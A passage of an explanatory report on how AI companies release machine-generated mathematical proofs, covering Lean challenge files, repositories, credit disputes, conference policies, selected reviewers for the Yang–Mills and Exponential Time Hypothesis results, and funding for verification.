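AGMAI asks companies to formalise proofs as far as possible and to include a *challenge file*, which contains the formal statement of the theorem without its proof. A program called Comparator then confirms that the full Lean proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. Readers then know which lines to compare with the company's claim. AGMAI would also like the files to record which Lean theorem corresponds to which result in the paper. Such a record could have made the differences in the Navier–Stokes lemmas easier to find.

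Companies should deposit their papers in scholarly repositories that they don't control, where each paper has a permanent identifier and later changes are recorded. A mathematician who has cited a lemma needs to know whether it has changed since she read it. OpenAI instead put its October manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the owner of a collection can change or delete the files. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that three were gone within 24 hours. AGMAI also favours repositories that allow comments, so that someone who finds a sign error can report it next to the paper.

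#### Credit

Before releasing a proof, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the same ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper.

Navier–Stokes led to an angry dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about his work with Levent Alpöge and of copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that Lean verification cannot "settle scientific credit or establish that the discovery process was fair". The prompts would show whether somebody had given the model a borrowed idea, but not whether the model had learned it from its training data.

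#### Whether OpenAI followed the advice

OpenAI's October release came a week after the recommendations and followed some of them. The company disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried and supplied Lean versions of many main results, but it used a private model and its own GitHub page. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) said that OpenAI had ignored the "central premise" of AGMAI's position and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

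AGMAI's first request was about private models, and OpenAI did not follow it. The group wrote the rest of its advice because it expected some companies to refuse. OpenAI's partial compliance makes the released proofs easier to check, but it does not entitle OpenAI to claim the group's approval.

### Repositories, journals and conferences

Publication rules mostly concern the people who submit a paper. In 2023 arXiv, where most mathematicians post preprints, said that authors must report significant use of tools that generate text, and that each author is responsible for the whole paper however its contents were produced. It also said that an AI tool cannot be an author. The journal *Nature* adopted similar rules that year, saying that an AI model cannot be held accountable for the work.

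A group of mathematicians released the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration says that results should have specific authors who take responsibility for their correctness, and that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. Scientific American reports that the group also wants researchers to disclose their use of AI and all papers to go through peer review.

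These rules work badly for a proof that nobody understands. An employee of an AI company can sign the paper and accept the blame if it is wrong, but she can't answer questions about the argument. If the company waits to publish until somebody can, other mathematicians lose months in which they could have studied the proof. AGMAI's separate route for results that nobody understands avoids this delay if a suitable repository will accept them.

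*Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, says that AI tools now let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and expects 1,200 to 1,600, or more, for 2027. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

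STOC's committee of 99 researchers therefore voted for four changes, which it describes as experiments:

- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Reviewers will see the authors' names, partly because the committee wants authors to stand behind their work.
- The organisers will post every submission publicly. This discourages unfinished drafts and allows reviewers to use AI models without breaching confidentiality.
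- Each submission needs a video, because the committee wants authors to present results they understand.

An author can meet all these requirements with a theorem that an AI system found, as long as she can explain it. The limit of five stops one person with an AI subscription from using up the reviewers' time, though it doesn't separate good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who can see names may favour famous authors, which is why many conferences hide the names.

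### Selected reviewers and the Yang–Mills text

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI released the results it announced on 26 October in three different ways. It published the mathematics result, a proof about how waves spread, for anyone to study. It also published the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but asked a group of computer scientists to examine and explain it. It gave the Yang–Mills material only to David Gross's group of five physicists, who would decide when to release it. OpenAI said it would not seek academic credit for its models and that members of the groups would get credit for their own write-ups.

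The day before, AGMAI had advised companies not to choose in advance who receives a result and presents it to the community. smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* lists AGMAI's reasons as unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. People who see a proof early can start on follow-up papers before their rivals know what it contains. The public may take a famous reviewer's name as an endorsement before she has checked anything. And a company can pick reviewers it expects to be friendly. Borrowed reputation is a risk for AGMAI too, as Hairer recognised, although the group doesn't judge individual proofs.

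#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis reviewers

Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams tried to limit these risks. In an open letter, they wrote that taking part did not certify the result. They also asked computer scientists to consider who should see AI results early, how to reward people who check and explain them, and how to support students. Williams said that the three had signed no confidentiality agreement and would receive no payment. Paturi told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that a company's announcement "cannot substitute for the community's assessment".

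Their warning was easy to act on because the paper and the Lean proof were public from the first day. Other researchers could start work without waiting for the three reviewers.

#### Thirty days without the Yang–Mills text

Nobody outside the physics group could do the same with Yang–Mills. Hindustan Times reports that the group wanted to "be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. In November the group released the Lean code with its verdict, but not the prose proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that withholding the proof no longer made sense, because within hours of the code's release other people had started using AI agents to write similar explanations. It called on the group to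 release everything and disband.

The group released the remaining material on 25 November, thirty days after the announcement. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend the delay, arguing that the check before release was worthwhile. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The group wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The group also found that OpenAI's text did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on. The physicists compare their delay to arXiv's practice of holding papers for a few days while moderators look at them, and say that their own questions are harder and take longer to answer.

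The weak theorem is a good reason to have experts check the statement, but it does little to justify keeping the material secret. Specialists outside the group could have found the same weakness if they had been able to read the material, just as Lean users found problems in Meta's textbook translations.

The comparison with arXiv also overlooks that the public usually hasn't heard of a result while arXiv is holding the paper. OpenAI had already announced its result to the press, so the claim circulated for a month without the text that critics needed to challenge it. This objection would not apply if the company had kept quiet until the check was over, though the five physicists would still have had a head start.

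Douglas and Gross's group conceded part of the argument. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues had planned to release the Lean proof only after validating it. In the later statement, they say that a group that applies a policy of delay should not also set it, and that physicists should discuss the policy openly, preferably through a professional society. Until then, they will release material as it arrives, labelled as unassessed, with a list of known problems. The experts' assessment will follow when it is ready.

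### Who pays for the checking

A drug company pays for the trials of its own molecules. It also pays the FDA a fee to review the results, which was about $4.3 million for a full application in the 2025 fiscal year. These expenses discourage companies from putting forward molecules they don't believe in. But an AI company can release hundreds of manuscripts at little extra cost, while other people do most of the reading.

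Journal referees usually work unpaid, so universities in effect pay for the check that the Clay rules require. The same is true of the three computer scientists who are examining the Exponential Time Hypothesis result. The Yang–Mills group does not mention pay in its November statements. It says it will recruit more experts and review some submissions from others as time permits.

AGMAI wants companies to pay for more of this work, both by covering the expense of writing up and formalising the proofs and by funding mathematicians to understand them. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that AGMAI repeated its call for such funding in October. The sums need not be large compared with the cost of the search. The middle estimate for one expert reading of the October manuscripts was 17,900 hours, which would cost about $1.8 million at an assumed $100 an hour. OpenAI's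 search for the Navier–Stokes proof cost more than $10 million, by the estimate in *A Modest Proposal*.

Under AGMAI's proposal, existing non-profit institutions would decide who receives the money, so that a company could not choose its own examiners or reward agreeable ones. Some conflicts of interest would remain. Critics of the FDA's fees have long worried that an agency that depends on companies for much of its budget may become too eager to approve their drugs, and mathematicians who came to rely on grants from AI companies could face similar pressure.
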